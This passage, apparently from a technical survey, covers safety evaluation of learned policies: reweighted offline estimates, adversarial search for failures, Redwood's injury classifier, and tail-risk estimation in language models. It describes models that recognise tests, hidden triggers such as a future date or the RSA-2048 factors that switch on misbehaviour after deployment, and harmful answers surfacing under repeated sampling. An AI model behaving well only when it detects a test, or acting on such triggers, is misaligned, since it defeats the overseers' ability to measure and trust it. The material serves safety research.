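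The proof of unbiasedness still holds. Suppose every action in the crowded aisle has a cost of 1, and someone chooses the fifth action before seeing the log. In 41% of logs with four crowded episodes, the action never appears and the estimate for that aisle is 0. In another 41%, it appears once and the estimate is 1.25. In the rest, the estimate is 2.5 or more. The average estimate is exactly 1, the true cost.

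An optimiser normally chooses a policy after seeing the log. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes learning from a fixed log as estimating each policy's value and then selecting a policy by the estimates. Four episodes can include at most four of the five actions, so every possible log omits at least one, and a policy that takes an omitted action has an estimated cost of 0 in the crowded aisle.

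### Why the sign matters

An episode with zero weight adds zero to the ordinary estimate. Safety costs are usually non-negative and minimised, so zero is the best an episode can contribute, and the optimiser can gain by choosing a policy that avoids the log. Avoiding the log brings no advantage when the optimiser maximises non-negative rewards, because zero is then the worst an episode can contribute.

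Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, point out that a policy which avoids every logged action then gets a perfect score. They recommend subtracting the highest possible cost before weighting. Adding it back afterwards gives a special case, with $b$ equal to the highest cost, of

$$\hat J_b(\pi)=b+\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,(c_i-b).$$

For the policy that takes the fifth action, this comes to $0.1+b/2$. The baseline $b$ is therefore the cost the formula assigns to the avoided episodes. Ordinary weighting sets $b$ to 0. Setting $b$ to 1 raises the estimate to 0.6. If no cost can exceed 1, the estimate is then on average at least as high as the true cost, even without coverage.

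A baseline can also be chosen to reduce the variance of the estimate. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that, for a policy fixed in advance and a large log, the baseline with the lowest variance is at least as accurate as self-normalisation. That baseline may be well below the highest cost, in which case an optimiser choosing the policy could still lower its estimated cost by avoiding the costly episodes in the log.

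Setting $b$ to the highest cost creates the opposite incentive, because every term $c_i-b$ is then zero or negative and larger weights lower the estimate. Suppose a log has 100 different starting points with one episode each, every action has a 50% chance of a cost of 1, and the behaviour policy chose among five actions at random. A policy that repeats every logged action has a weight of 5 on every episode. If half the logged episodes had a cost, its estimate is $1+5\times(0.5-1)=-1.5$, which is impossible for a cost between 0 and 1.

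Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call both effects propensity overfitting, because the policy fits the logged action probabilities ("propensities") instead of the costs. They turned labelled datasets into logs of guesses and trained an algorithm on them that penalised variance. On a dataset with 22 possible labels per item, the results depended heavily on the sign of the loss:

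| Estimator and loss | Average weight | Wrong labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, positive loss | 0.000 | 17.3 |
| Ordinary, negative loss | 2.80 | 2.2 |
| Self-normalised, either sign | 0.94 | 2.1 |

With a positive loss, the algorithm learned to avoid the logged actions almost completely and did worse than random guessing. Self-normalisation prevented this, because adding a constant to every loss raises all its estimates by the same amount. But it doesn't stop a policy from avoiding only the high-loss part of a log, as the robot does in the crowded aisle.

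### Changing where the episodes start

Liu and colleagues, in their work on eligible actions, trace this remaining problem to the starting states. A policy can change what happens after a patient arrives, but not how sick the patient is on arrival. Let $\hat p(x)$ be the share of logged episodes that start in state $x$, $W(x)$ their share of the total weight, $J(x)$ the policy's true cost from there and $\hat J(x)$ the weighted average of the logged costs. The self-normalised estimate then splits into three parts:

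$$\hat J_{\text{SN}}=\underbrace{\sum_x\hat p(x)J(x)}_{\text{true cost from the logged starts}}+\underbrace{\sum_x\big(W(x)-\hat p(x)\big)J(x)}_{\text{shifted starts}}+\underbrace{\sum_x W(x)\big(\hat J(x)-J(x)\big)}_{\text{error within each start}}.$$

(The paper states this for rewards and reverses the subtraction in the middle term, but the parts add up only with the sign used here.) For the robot that takes the fifth action, the first part is 0.6. The crowded aisle makes up half the episodes but gets no weight, so the second part is $-0.5\times1+0.5\times0.2=-0.4$. The third part is zero, so the estimate is 0.2, and the whole error comes from treating the robot as if it never started in the crowded aisle.

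In their main example, one action earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0 in half the starting states. In the other half, half the actions earn −1 and the rest earn −5. The best possible policy averages 0. Suppose the log is small and contains a single reward of 1. A policy can repeat that action and choose unlogged actions everywhere else, which puts all the weight on one episode and gives a self-normalised estimate of 1. Wherever the log shows a reward of −1, this policy avoids the best available action and may pick one that earns −5.

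Longer episodes make it easier for a policy to avoid the evidence, even with only two actions per step. In another example, a risky first action earns 1 half the time and otherwise leads to ten further choices, which always end in −5. Its true value is $0.5\times1+0.5\times(-5)=-2$. The ten choices allow 1,024 possible sequences, so a log of a few hundred episodes must leave some out. If a policy takes the risky action and would then follow a missing sequence, every bad outcome in the log gets a weight of zero, and the policy's estimated value is 1.

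### Why common safeguards miss it

**Held-out logs.** The general safety test described earlier uses data that played no part in choosing the policy, but a second log from the same behaviour policy often lacks the same actions as the first. If the behaviour policy takes the fifth action in 1% of crowded episodes, a held-out log with 50 crowded episodes has a 61% chance of containing no examples of that action in them, and the policy then looks as safe as before.

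A valid statistical bound would prevent a false pass, but it would require many episodes. Because the weights can reach 100 here, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 1.5 million episodes to reduce its margin to 0.1 at 95% confidence. Bounds based on the normal distribution look much tighter, but *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), a study of advertising logs, warns that they probably fail when the weights are very large relative to the number of samples.

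**Variance penalties** favour policies whose estimates vary little. In the robot example, every episode with nonzero weight for the fifth action has a cost of 0.2, so its estimated variance is zero. The first action has a standard error of about 0.22, so the penalty falls only on the policy whose danger is visible. The effective sample size is also misleading, because it is higher for the fifth action (4) than for the first (2.8).

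**Limits based on the behaviour policy** allow only actions that the policy takes with some minimum probability. It takes the fifth action 20% of the time, so any threshold below 20% allows that action. If the behaviour policy is unknown, analysts have to estimate it. In a large state space, each exact state usually appears only once, and an estimate that draws on other states can assign a substantial probability to an action that nobody took in a similar situation.

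### Allowing only actions seen nearby

Liu and colleagues' remedy restricts the policy to eligible actions, meaning those taken in the same state or in a logged state within a distance $\delta$. During training, the algorithm sets the probability of every other action to zero and rescales the rest. The robot could no longer choose the fifth action in the crowded aisle. If no eligible action there is safe enough, the algorithm may find no policy within the limit. That is the right conclusion from this log, even if the fifth action is in fact safe.

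They compared this method with one that used only a variance penalty and another that restricted actions based on their probability under the behaviour policy. The first test simulated 30 months of chemotherapy for brain tumours, with 1,000 episodes for training and 1,000 for validation. Scores were scaled so that random treatment gets 0 and the best policy trained directly in the simulator gets 100. PQL, a cautious method that learns action values, assumes that the observed state contains everything relevant to the future. This assumption was false in the original simulator but true in a modified version.

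| Method | Original: true value | Original: overestimate | Modified: true value | Modified: overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions | 95.9 | −1.3 | 89.5 | 5.1 |
| Variance penalty | 77.3 | 15.7 | 63.3 | 30.8 |
| Behaviour-policy limit | 77.0 | 16.1 | 69.2 | 24.9 |
| PQL | 19.6 | 74.5 | 100.0 | −2.7 |

The overestimate is the gap between the value on the validation log and the value in the simulator, so it is direct evidence that held-out data can fail to reveal the problem. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only five runs, and the standard errors for the variance penalty and the behaviour-policy limit were 10 to 15 points. PQL did best in the modified simulator, so eligible actions are mainly useful when the recorded state is incomplete, as it usually is in medicine.

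The second test used records of 14,971 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 25 combinations of treatments. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and 0 otherwise, so the self-normalised training estimate is 100 minus the percentage of weight on patients who died. This gives the middle column below.

| Method | Training weight on patients who died | Implied training estimate | Test estimate | Effective sample size in the test |
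|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions | 2.8% | 97.2 | 92.3 | 437 |
| Variance penalty | 0.3% | 99.7 | 86.9 | 289 |
| Behaviour-policy limit | 0.1% | 99.9 | 90.2 | 298 |

About 19% of the 2,995 test patients died under the doctors' treatment. A better policy would save some of those patients and should give less weight to the fatal cases, but no policy is likely to save nearly everyone. The gap between training and test estimates is smallest with eligible actions.

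These results don't establish that the policy would save lives. The test score is a reweighted estimate, its confidence interval overlaps with that of the behaviour-policy limit, and it fell from 92.3 to 86.4 when the researchers modelled the doctors' behaviour with a neural network. Liu and colleagues considered only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200 in validation. Without that rule, PQL's test estimate rose to 96.3, but its effective sample size was 1.3 patients.

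They also tested the methods on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, after removing the pole's speed from the recorded state. Eligible actions scored 76.2, compared with 68.4 for the behaviour-policy limit and 67.1 for the variance penalty. These scores were again reweighted estimates, with effective sample sizes of only 32 to 36.

The distance $\delta$ sets how much caution the method adds. In the sepsis data, raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 increased the training estimate from 91.6 to 99.1, but the test estimate peaked at 91.5 with a distance of 0.8. The choice of $\delta$ also depends on whether states with similar recorded measurements carry similar risks. The rule removes the advantage of choosing actions with no nearby evidence, but an action that was tried once nearby and happened to go well remains eligible, so luck can still inflate the estimate.

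### Checking the weights at each start

The weights should average about 1, so an average far from 1 is a warning. The check has to cover each starting point separately, because if the robot's weights are 0 in the crowded aisle and 2 in the clear one, they still average 1 overall.

*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a case where more data would not bring the average weight back to 1. The logged actions are numbers within a fixed range, and a new policy can move some of its probability to or beyond the edge of that range, where there are no logged actions. The average weight then falls, and because self-normalisation divides by that average, the estimated reward rises.

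Separate checks need several episodes from each start. With only one, requiring a weight of 1 would force the new policy to give the logged action the same probability as the behaviour policy did. Analysts can group similar starts instead, but small groups produce false alarms. A policy chosen in advance to take the fifth action would have an average weight of zero in 41% of logs with four crowded episodes. A failed check therefore shows that the evidence is missing, but not whether the policy is gaming the estimate.

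### Pessimistic bounds

Offline learning algorithms often use pessimism, which means assuming that a policy is worse than its estimate by an amount that grows as the evidence gets thinner. For a reward this lowers the estimate, and for a cost it raises it. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, study problems with a single decision and rewards between 0 and 1. They add a small constant $\gamma$, unrelated to the discount factor, to the denominator of each weight:

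$$\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)+\gamma}.$$

This shrinks the largest weights and pulls the estimate towards zero, which is pessimistic only because the rewards are non-negative. Applied directly to a cost, the same change would be optimistic. With $\gamma=0.01$, an action that the behaviour policy took 1% of the time would have a weight of 50 instead of 100, which would halve its estimated cost. Capping the weights has the same drawback.

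The solution is to treat $1-c$ as the reward. Their bound on overestimated rewards then becomes an upper bound on cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy in a finite set $\Pi$ satisfies

$$J_C(\pi)\le1-\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid s_i)+\gamma}\,(1-c_i)+\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{2\gamma n}.$$

The bound holds for all the policies at once, so it remains valid for whichever one the optimiser picks. Avoided episodes now count as if they had the maximum cost.

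The drawback is that safe policies look more dangerous than they are. With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 episodes, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.01$, a policy that never incurs a cost, and whose actions the behaviour policy took 20% of the time, gets a bound of about 0.10. Lowering the bound to 0.02 takes about 250,000 episodes and a smaller $\gamma$.

Gabbianelli and colleagues warn that a large pessimistic adjustment can overwhelm the data, so that an algorithm ranks policies that have never earned any reward above policies with good but uncertain results. In some of their experiments, the behaviour policy's probabilities were as low as $10^{-100}$, and an older method could produce enormous adjustments even with its parameter set to $10^{-20}$. Their own method worked well over a wide range of settings.

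Long episodes are a harder problem. In the example with 20 random choices, every trajectory has a probability of about one in a million. Adding 0.01 to the denominator reduces the weight of a match from a million to about 100, so for any policy that follows one fixed sequence, the bound is close to the maximum cost.

### Reweighting states directly

Stationary-distribution correction avoids multiplying the ratios for a whole episode. It weights each logged step by

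$$w(s,a)=\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and $d^D(s,a)$ is the share of such steps in the log. The average of $w(s,a)$ times the recorded cost, divided by one minus the discount factor, is the new policy's expected discounted cost.

COptiDICE, the method of Lee and colleagues mentioned earlier, searches for the visits $d$ that earn the most reward within the cost limit, with a penalty for differing from the log. The visits must also satisfy a flow condition, in which $\gamma$ is again the discount factor:

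$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}d(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a').$$

The time spent in a state must equal the contribution from episodes that start there plus the arrivals from other states. The robot starts in the crowded aisle half the time, so its share of visits there can't be zero, which means the weights there can't all be zero. The condition rules out the shifted starts that Liu and colleagues describe if the algorithm satisfies it accurately, but neural networks satisfy it only approximately.

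Limiting the estimated cost still led to frequent violations in Lee and colleagues' experiments. COptiDICE therefore computes an upper estimate, which is the highest cost that any reweighting of the logged steps can produce while staying within a set KL divergence of the original log and satisfying a version of the flow condition. Without the flow condition, a divergence of 0.014 is enough to raise the share of steps with a violation from 0.1% to 1%. But if the log contains no violations, every reweighting has a cost of zero, so the upper estimate is also zero.

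Lee and colleagues tested this on 10,000 small random environments with a cost limit of 0.1. When the data came from a policy with a cost of 0.11, every competing method violated the limit severely, partly because these methods stayed close to the unsafe policy that produced the data. COptiDICE generally met the limit, but it lost some reward when data were scarce. On simulated control tasks, it was also more robust than the version without the upper estimate.

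### Correcting actions without correcting states

To make training more stable, later researchers developed semi-gradient versions of OptiDICE, which is COptiDICE without a cost limit. Their updates ignore part of the effect that changing the network has on the next state's value. These versions earn high rewards, but *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) shows that their weights no longer measure visits. The method it analyses produces only the ratio of action probabilities in each state, $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_D(a\mid s)$, where $\pi_D$ is the policy that the log reflects.

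In the fork example from the previous section, the old policy entered the corridor 5% of the time and the new one enters it 55% of the time, but both drive the same way inside. The correct weight for every step in the corridor is therefore 11, which raises the estimated cost from 0.50 to 5.45. Weighting each step only by its own ratio of action probabilities misses this increase. That ratio is 11 for the turn into the corridor, but the turn has no cost. Inside the corridor the ratio is 1, so the estimate stays at 0.50. The new policy would appear to be well under a cost limit of 5, although the correctly weighted estimate exceeds it.

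This fault affects the semi-gradient variants but not COptiDICE, whose full-gradient training keeps the flow condition. However, COptiDICE can assign zero weight to every action in some logged states. It then learns nothing about how to act there, so a robot that reaches such a state has no trained response. The semi-gradient methods always give nonzero weight to at least one action in each state.

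Kim and colleagues combine the two approaches in CORSDICE, which learns the action ratios with semi-gradient training, solves a second problem to find the ratio of state visits, $d^\pi(s)/d^D(s)$, and multiplies the two ratios. They checked the correction on three simulated robots by comparing predicted and actual discounted returns. The typical error fell from 90.6 to 20.7 on Hopper, from 87.6 to 26.4 on HalfCheetah and from 111.6 to 9.2 on Walker2d.

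They then compared CORSDICE with COptiDICE on 38 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark for learning safely from fixed data. A normalised cost of 1 corresponds to the limit.

| Group of tasks | COptiDICE: reward | COptiDICE: cost | CORSDICE: reward | CORSDICE: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21) | 0.48 | 1.78 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 0.59 | 1.47 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.73 | 1.58 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

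CORSDICE kept its average cost below the limit on all 38 tasks. COptiDICE did so on only 12, and its cost on one more rounded to 1.00. Where COptiDICE earned higher rewards, it did so largely by breaking the limit. On one task where both methods stayed within the limit, which required a car to run at a safe speed, CORSDICE earned a reward of 0.97 and COptiDICE earned 0.30.

The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the better cost estimate, because CORSDICE also trains its policy differently. The reported costs are averages over five training runs with 20 episodes each, so an individual policy may still exceed the limit. Like every method that reweights a log, CORSDICE can't estimate a ratio for a state and action missing from the log.

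## Searching for the violations that ordinary sampling misses

A tester who can choose an agent's starting situation can collect the missing evidence without waiting for the agent to get into trouble on its own. The tester can start the agent where it is most likely to fail, count the failures, and then correct the count for having picked hard cases.

### Learning with catastrophes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an ideal version of this search, which he called "learning with catastrophes". A catastrophe here is a failure so bad that even one is unacceptable, such as a self-driving car speeding through a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. During training, an overseer can judge whether any episode is catastrophic, including invented ones. Once the agent is in use, there is no time to ask the overseer, and a single catastrophe counts as complete failure.

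Before each real episode, the ideal procedure would work as follows:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If any run is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. If none is, let the agent act.

This procedure eventually finishes if the agent learns well enough and some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment. For such a policy to exist, the overseer must blame the agent only for bad decisions in plausible situations, not for accidents nobody could have prevented. The agent gains nothing by avoiding a dangerous state, because the search puts it there anyway.

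Step 1 is the obstacle, because the number of possible environments grows exponentially. Practical methods replace the exhaustive search with an adversary, a person or program that looks for failures. The agent then learns only from the failures the adversary finds.

### A predictor trained on weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) built an adversary to search for failures in two simulated agents. One agent drove a car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose and failed if it fell. The adversary could choose the track or the starting pose, but not the random events that followed.

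After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 episodes from random poses would have had a 6.5% chance of producing no falls. Training a network to predict falls would take many examples of them, so collecting enough from this agent would have taken far more episodes than training the agent did.

Uesato and colleagues trained a network on records already collected during training from the agent's earlier versions, which had fallen much more often than the finished agent. The network learned to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and how far training had progressed. To find a failure, the program drew a batch of random starts, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

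| Agent | Episodes to find a failure, random starts | Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

The figures are medians over five agents of each kind. The search for a fall shrank from 77 hours of computing time to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

### Why the sampler uses a square root

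To estimate how often the agent fails, rather than just find one failure, the tester draws starting conditions from a new distribution $q$ and weights each outcome by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the natural probability of starting condition $x$. This is the importance weighting of the previous section, applied to starting conditions instead of actions.

Let $f(x)$ be the agent's probability of failing from start $x$. The average of the weighted outcomes is right for any $q$ that covers all the failures, so the best $q$ is the one with the lowest variance. That means minimising the expected square of a weighted outcome, which satisfies

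$$\sum_x\frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}\;\ge\;\Big(\sum_x p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}\Big)^2$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, so the tester should favour each start by the square root of its failure probability.

It may seem more natural to favour starts by the failure probability itself. But with $q$ proportional to $p(x)f(x)$, the left-hand side equals the true failure rate, exactly as it does for random sampling, and all the effort of finding hard cases is wasted. Suppose 1% of starts are hard, with a 25% chance of failure, and the rest have a 0.01% chance:

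| How the tester picks starts | Share of runs from hard starts | Weight of a failure from an easy start | Variance relative to random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 1 | 100% |
| Favoured by $\sqrt{f}$ | 34% | 1.5 | 8% |
| Favoured by $f$ | 96% | 26 | 100% |

The last method sees many failures, but it runs so few easy starts that an occasional failure among them throws the estimate off.

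The program draws random starts and accepts each with probability $\sqrt{\hat f(x)}$, where $\hat f$ is the network's prediction. It runs the agent from each accepted start and divides the outcome, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, by $\sqrt{\hat f(x)}$. It then multiplies the average of these values by the mean of $\sqrt{\hat f}$ over many random starts, which requires no further runs of the agent.

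This method needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000, to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. These reductions, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those in the search for a single failure, because a search only has to find one kind of failure, while an estimate has to include every kind that contributes much to the total.

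Better estimates also help testers choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. With random starts, 36 never fell during the evaluation, so the tester would have had to pick one of those at random. The predictor let the tester pick a version that was over three times as robust.

### When weak and strong agents fail differently

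The method assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same situations as its weaker predecessors, only less often. The network has to predict which starts are riskier than others, but its estimates of absolute risk can be wrong. If it overstates every risk tenfold, the ranking of starts is unchanged, and the correction at the end cancels the error.

Suppose the finished agent in the example above has a new weakness. It now fails half the time from 0.1% of starts, but its predecessors handled these starts easily, so the network rates them as safe. In 1,000 runs, the square-root sampler has a 71% chance of producing no failure of this kind, compared with 61% for random sampling. The estimate is still right on average, because the rare failures that do turn up carry large weights, but most of the time it is too low.

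Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe two safeguards. For the humanoid, they used a network that predicts a higher risk of failure for starting conditions unlike any in its training data. A tester can also run random sampling alongside the method and rely on the random sampling if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

The method also depends on the tester's control over the starting conditions. If a fall depends mostly on chance events later in the episode, choosing the pose carefully will save little. The starts must also come from the distribution that the agent will meet in use. Within those limits, the agent can't make its record look better by avoiding hard starts, because it doesn't choose them. (The violation-seeking policy described earlier also collects failures on purpose, but it does so by acting in the agent's place.)

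### Feeding the failures back

Uesato and colleagues measured the finished agent without training it further. Adversarial training, by contrast, adds the failures to the training data so that the agent learns to avoid them, so replaying those failures later can miss the ones that remain. Their driving agent had already gone through a form of adversarial training. When they replayed the usable starts that had caused crashes during training, fewer than 20, none caused a crash. Yet the typical driving agent still crashed about once in 1,000 episodes from random starts.

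In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the non-profit Redwood Research tried to make a language system extremely reliable this way. One model added a sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any addition that introduced an injury to a character. The researchers treated a missed injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

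The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled excerpts. Contractors and programs then attacked it in three rounds, and after each round the researchers trained a new classifier that included the new examples:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand. They tried to describe injuries that the classifier would rate as less than 5% likely to be one.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these examples, which added another 12,514.
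3. Contractors produced 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

Human labellers found an injury in 46% of the hand-written examples, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of those made with the tool. The researchers kept the total amount of training data the same for every classifier by removing ordinary excerpts as they added adversarial ones. They also set a very strict threshold, blocking anything that a classifier rated as more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury. This blocked about a quarter of harmless excerpts but barely reduced the quality of the stories.

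| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Missed injuries in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Finding a failure took about twice as long after training. In the conference proceedings abstract, Ziegler and colleagues report that the time tripled when people searched without the tool, but their full paper gives a factor of 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The random test couldn't show whether ordinary failures had become rarer. It took 100,033 labelled excerpts to find 2,447 injuries, and the best and worst classifiers differed by a single miss. If training had halved the true rate of misses, the results could easily have looked the same.

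The team later judged the project less successful than it had hoped. One researcher needed about 40 minutes with the tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the final classifier rated it as only 0.1% likely to be an injury. The team had asked the contractors to push the score as low as possible rather than to find the worst injuries, so they mostly wrote borderline cases and the classifier had few blatant failures to learn from.

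### Learning to recognise the test

Adversarial examples often share incidental features, such as odd word choices left by a rewriting tool. A model can lower its training loss by becoming cautious whenever these features appear, without becoming safer elsewhere. Ziegler's team came to suspect that this explained much of the improvement it had measured. If so, training gamed the estimate, because it reduced the failure rate on adversarial tests by more than the failure rate in use.

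The results from hand-written attacks are some evidence against this explanation. Contractors who attacked the final classifier without the tool also needed about twice as long, and their examples would not have contained the tool's word choices. But the training data also included hand-written attacks, so the classifier could have learned their patterns too.

One reply is that frequent updates would stop the classifier from relying on signs that an example is artificial. Ziegler's team updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool, and many contractors kept using the same simple tactics. With more frequent updates, the classifier would soon have blocked examples that looked artificial, and the contractors would have had to write ones that looked like ordinary stories. The argument is plausible, but it requires an adversary that can produce realistic failures, and the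 team didn't test it.

An adversary that has to write an actual input can't produce some of the cues that could trigger misbehavior. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, but an adversary that can't find them can't write the input. If someone later publishes the factors, they may appear in the model's inputs during use. The date is a simpler cue. A model could behave well in every test, then misbehave once it reads text from a later year.

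Developers now rely on this kind of training and testing for their most capable models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is more resistant to manipulative prompts partly because of new robustness training. It also describes a programme in which internal and external testers look for weaknesses, which the company then fixes. However, the AI news outlet Transformer reported that mentions of being tested appeared much more often in Astra's written reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may recognise tests even more often than these mentions suggest. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were little evidence either way about the model's alignment.

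A clean result is weaker evidence when the model recognises the tests. Recognition doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in them, and these reports don't show that adversarial training caused it. But suppose a model passes 1,000 tests and recognises 900 of them. If it would behave well in any test it recognised, only the other 100 provide evidence. By the rule for clean records given earlier, those 100 rule out a failure rate above 3%, whereas 1,000 informative tests would rule out one above 0.3%.

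Tests that developers write after training avoid part of the problem, because the model can't have learned those particular examples, but it may still recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) specifies which of its alignment tests the company built after training, and warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Searching over descriptions

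In the RSA-2048 example, an adversary that can't write the dangerous input can still describe it as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano proposed letting the adversary submit such descriptions, called pseudo-inputs. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops the idea in detail.

Let $C(M,x)$ mean that model $M$ behaves unacceptably on input $x$, and let $\alpha(x)$ mean that $x$ fits the description $\alpha$. Hubinger approximates the probability of unacceptable behaviour in use as

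$$P\big(C(M,x)\big)\approx\max_{\alpha}\;P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P\big(C(M,x)\mid\alpha(x)\big),$$

where $x$ comes from the inputs the model will meet in use. If one input in a million will contain the factors, and the model misbehaves on 90% of those, the product is 0.0000009. That sounds negligible, but it would mean about 900 failures in a billion inputs. The penalty during training is this product for the description that the adversary submits.

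The product is the probability that an input both fits the description and causes a failure, so it can't exceed the true probability of failure, but it can be much lower. If a model has ten unrelated triggers that are equally likely to come up, a description of one trigger accounts for only a tenth of the risk. A description such as "any input on which the model misbehaves" would make the formula exact, but it wouldn't help anyone calculate the probability of failure.

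The second factor is the hard one to estimate, because nobody can run the model on an input that can't be written down. In Hubinger's scheme, an overseer estimates it by inspecting the model's internal workings. The overseer is a strengthened version of the model, for example one that works with people and has more time to think. If it can't tell what the model would do, it should remain uncertain and keep the penalty high. This protects against hidden triggers, but a safe model then passes only if the overseer understands it well enough to be confident.

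Hubinger considers this the most critical condition, since a capable model that is also this transparent may be hard to find or may not exist. A misaligned model could also produce a misaligned overseer, so he suggests using an older version that people already trust as the overseer, and checking new versions before they have changed enough to deceive it. The proposal lists what inspection tools would have to achieve, and Hubinger reports no experiment with a trained model.

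Latent adversarial training is a related, more practical method. The adversary alters the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, instead of writing an input, and the model is trained to behave well despite the change. In principle, the adversary could imitate the effect of seeing the factors without having them. It is hard to decide how large a change to allow, because an adversary with unlimited control can make any model fail, while a tightly restricted one may miss changes that real inputs would cause. Finding the right change may also be no easier than finding the right input.

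### Estimating risk from a model's internals

An evaluator may need only the probability of a failure, not an example of one. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating this probability by analyzing the network's computations. The paper treats the model and a program that detects catastrophes as one network, which outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs and approximates the distribution of activations in each successive layer, up to the final output, which gives the probability of a 1.

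For example, suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if the same unusual situation activates all 20, the probability is 1%. The estimate depends on how the features are related in rare cases, and ordinary data contain few such cases.

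*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for estimating the probability that a model's next word or word fragment is a particular one, when the true probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The method splits the final activations for each input into a part that favours the chosen word and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. A thousand inputs therefore give a million combinations, some of which may produce the word even though none of the original inputs did. The method removes correlations from the activations before splitting them, but uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other, and when they do, the estimate is biased.

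The Alignment Research Center reports that its approach had not yet beaten methods based on importance sampling. It also hopes to use such estimates in training, by adjusting the model until its estimated risk is low. That would bring back the problem of selection, because if the estimate assumes that features are independent, training could lower it by making them look unrelated on ordinary inputs while they still become active together in a catastrophe.

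### Measuring rare outputs by sampling

Language models add some randomness to their choice of words, so a model that refuses a harmful request a thousand times may still comply on the next attempt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models that had all gone through safety training. They compared one response per request, made of the most probable words, with 10,000 random ones:

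| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the responses, and there were so many that even rare mistakes could affect the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of requests. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's mistakes were rarer than that. If the judge is equally accurate for every model, its mistakes can explain at most about 18 percentage points of any figure in the last column.

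To avoid drawing 10,000 responses each time, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They computed the vector by comparing the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples. They then sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful response by how much less probable it was under the original model. To keep these weights stable, they could mix the two versions' word probabilities, or generate only the beginning of a response with the unsafe version and the rest with the original. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000.

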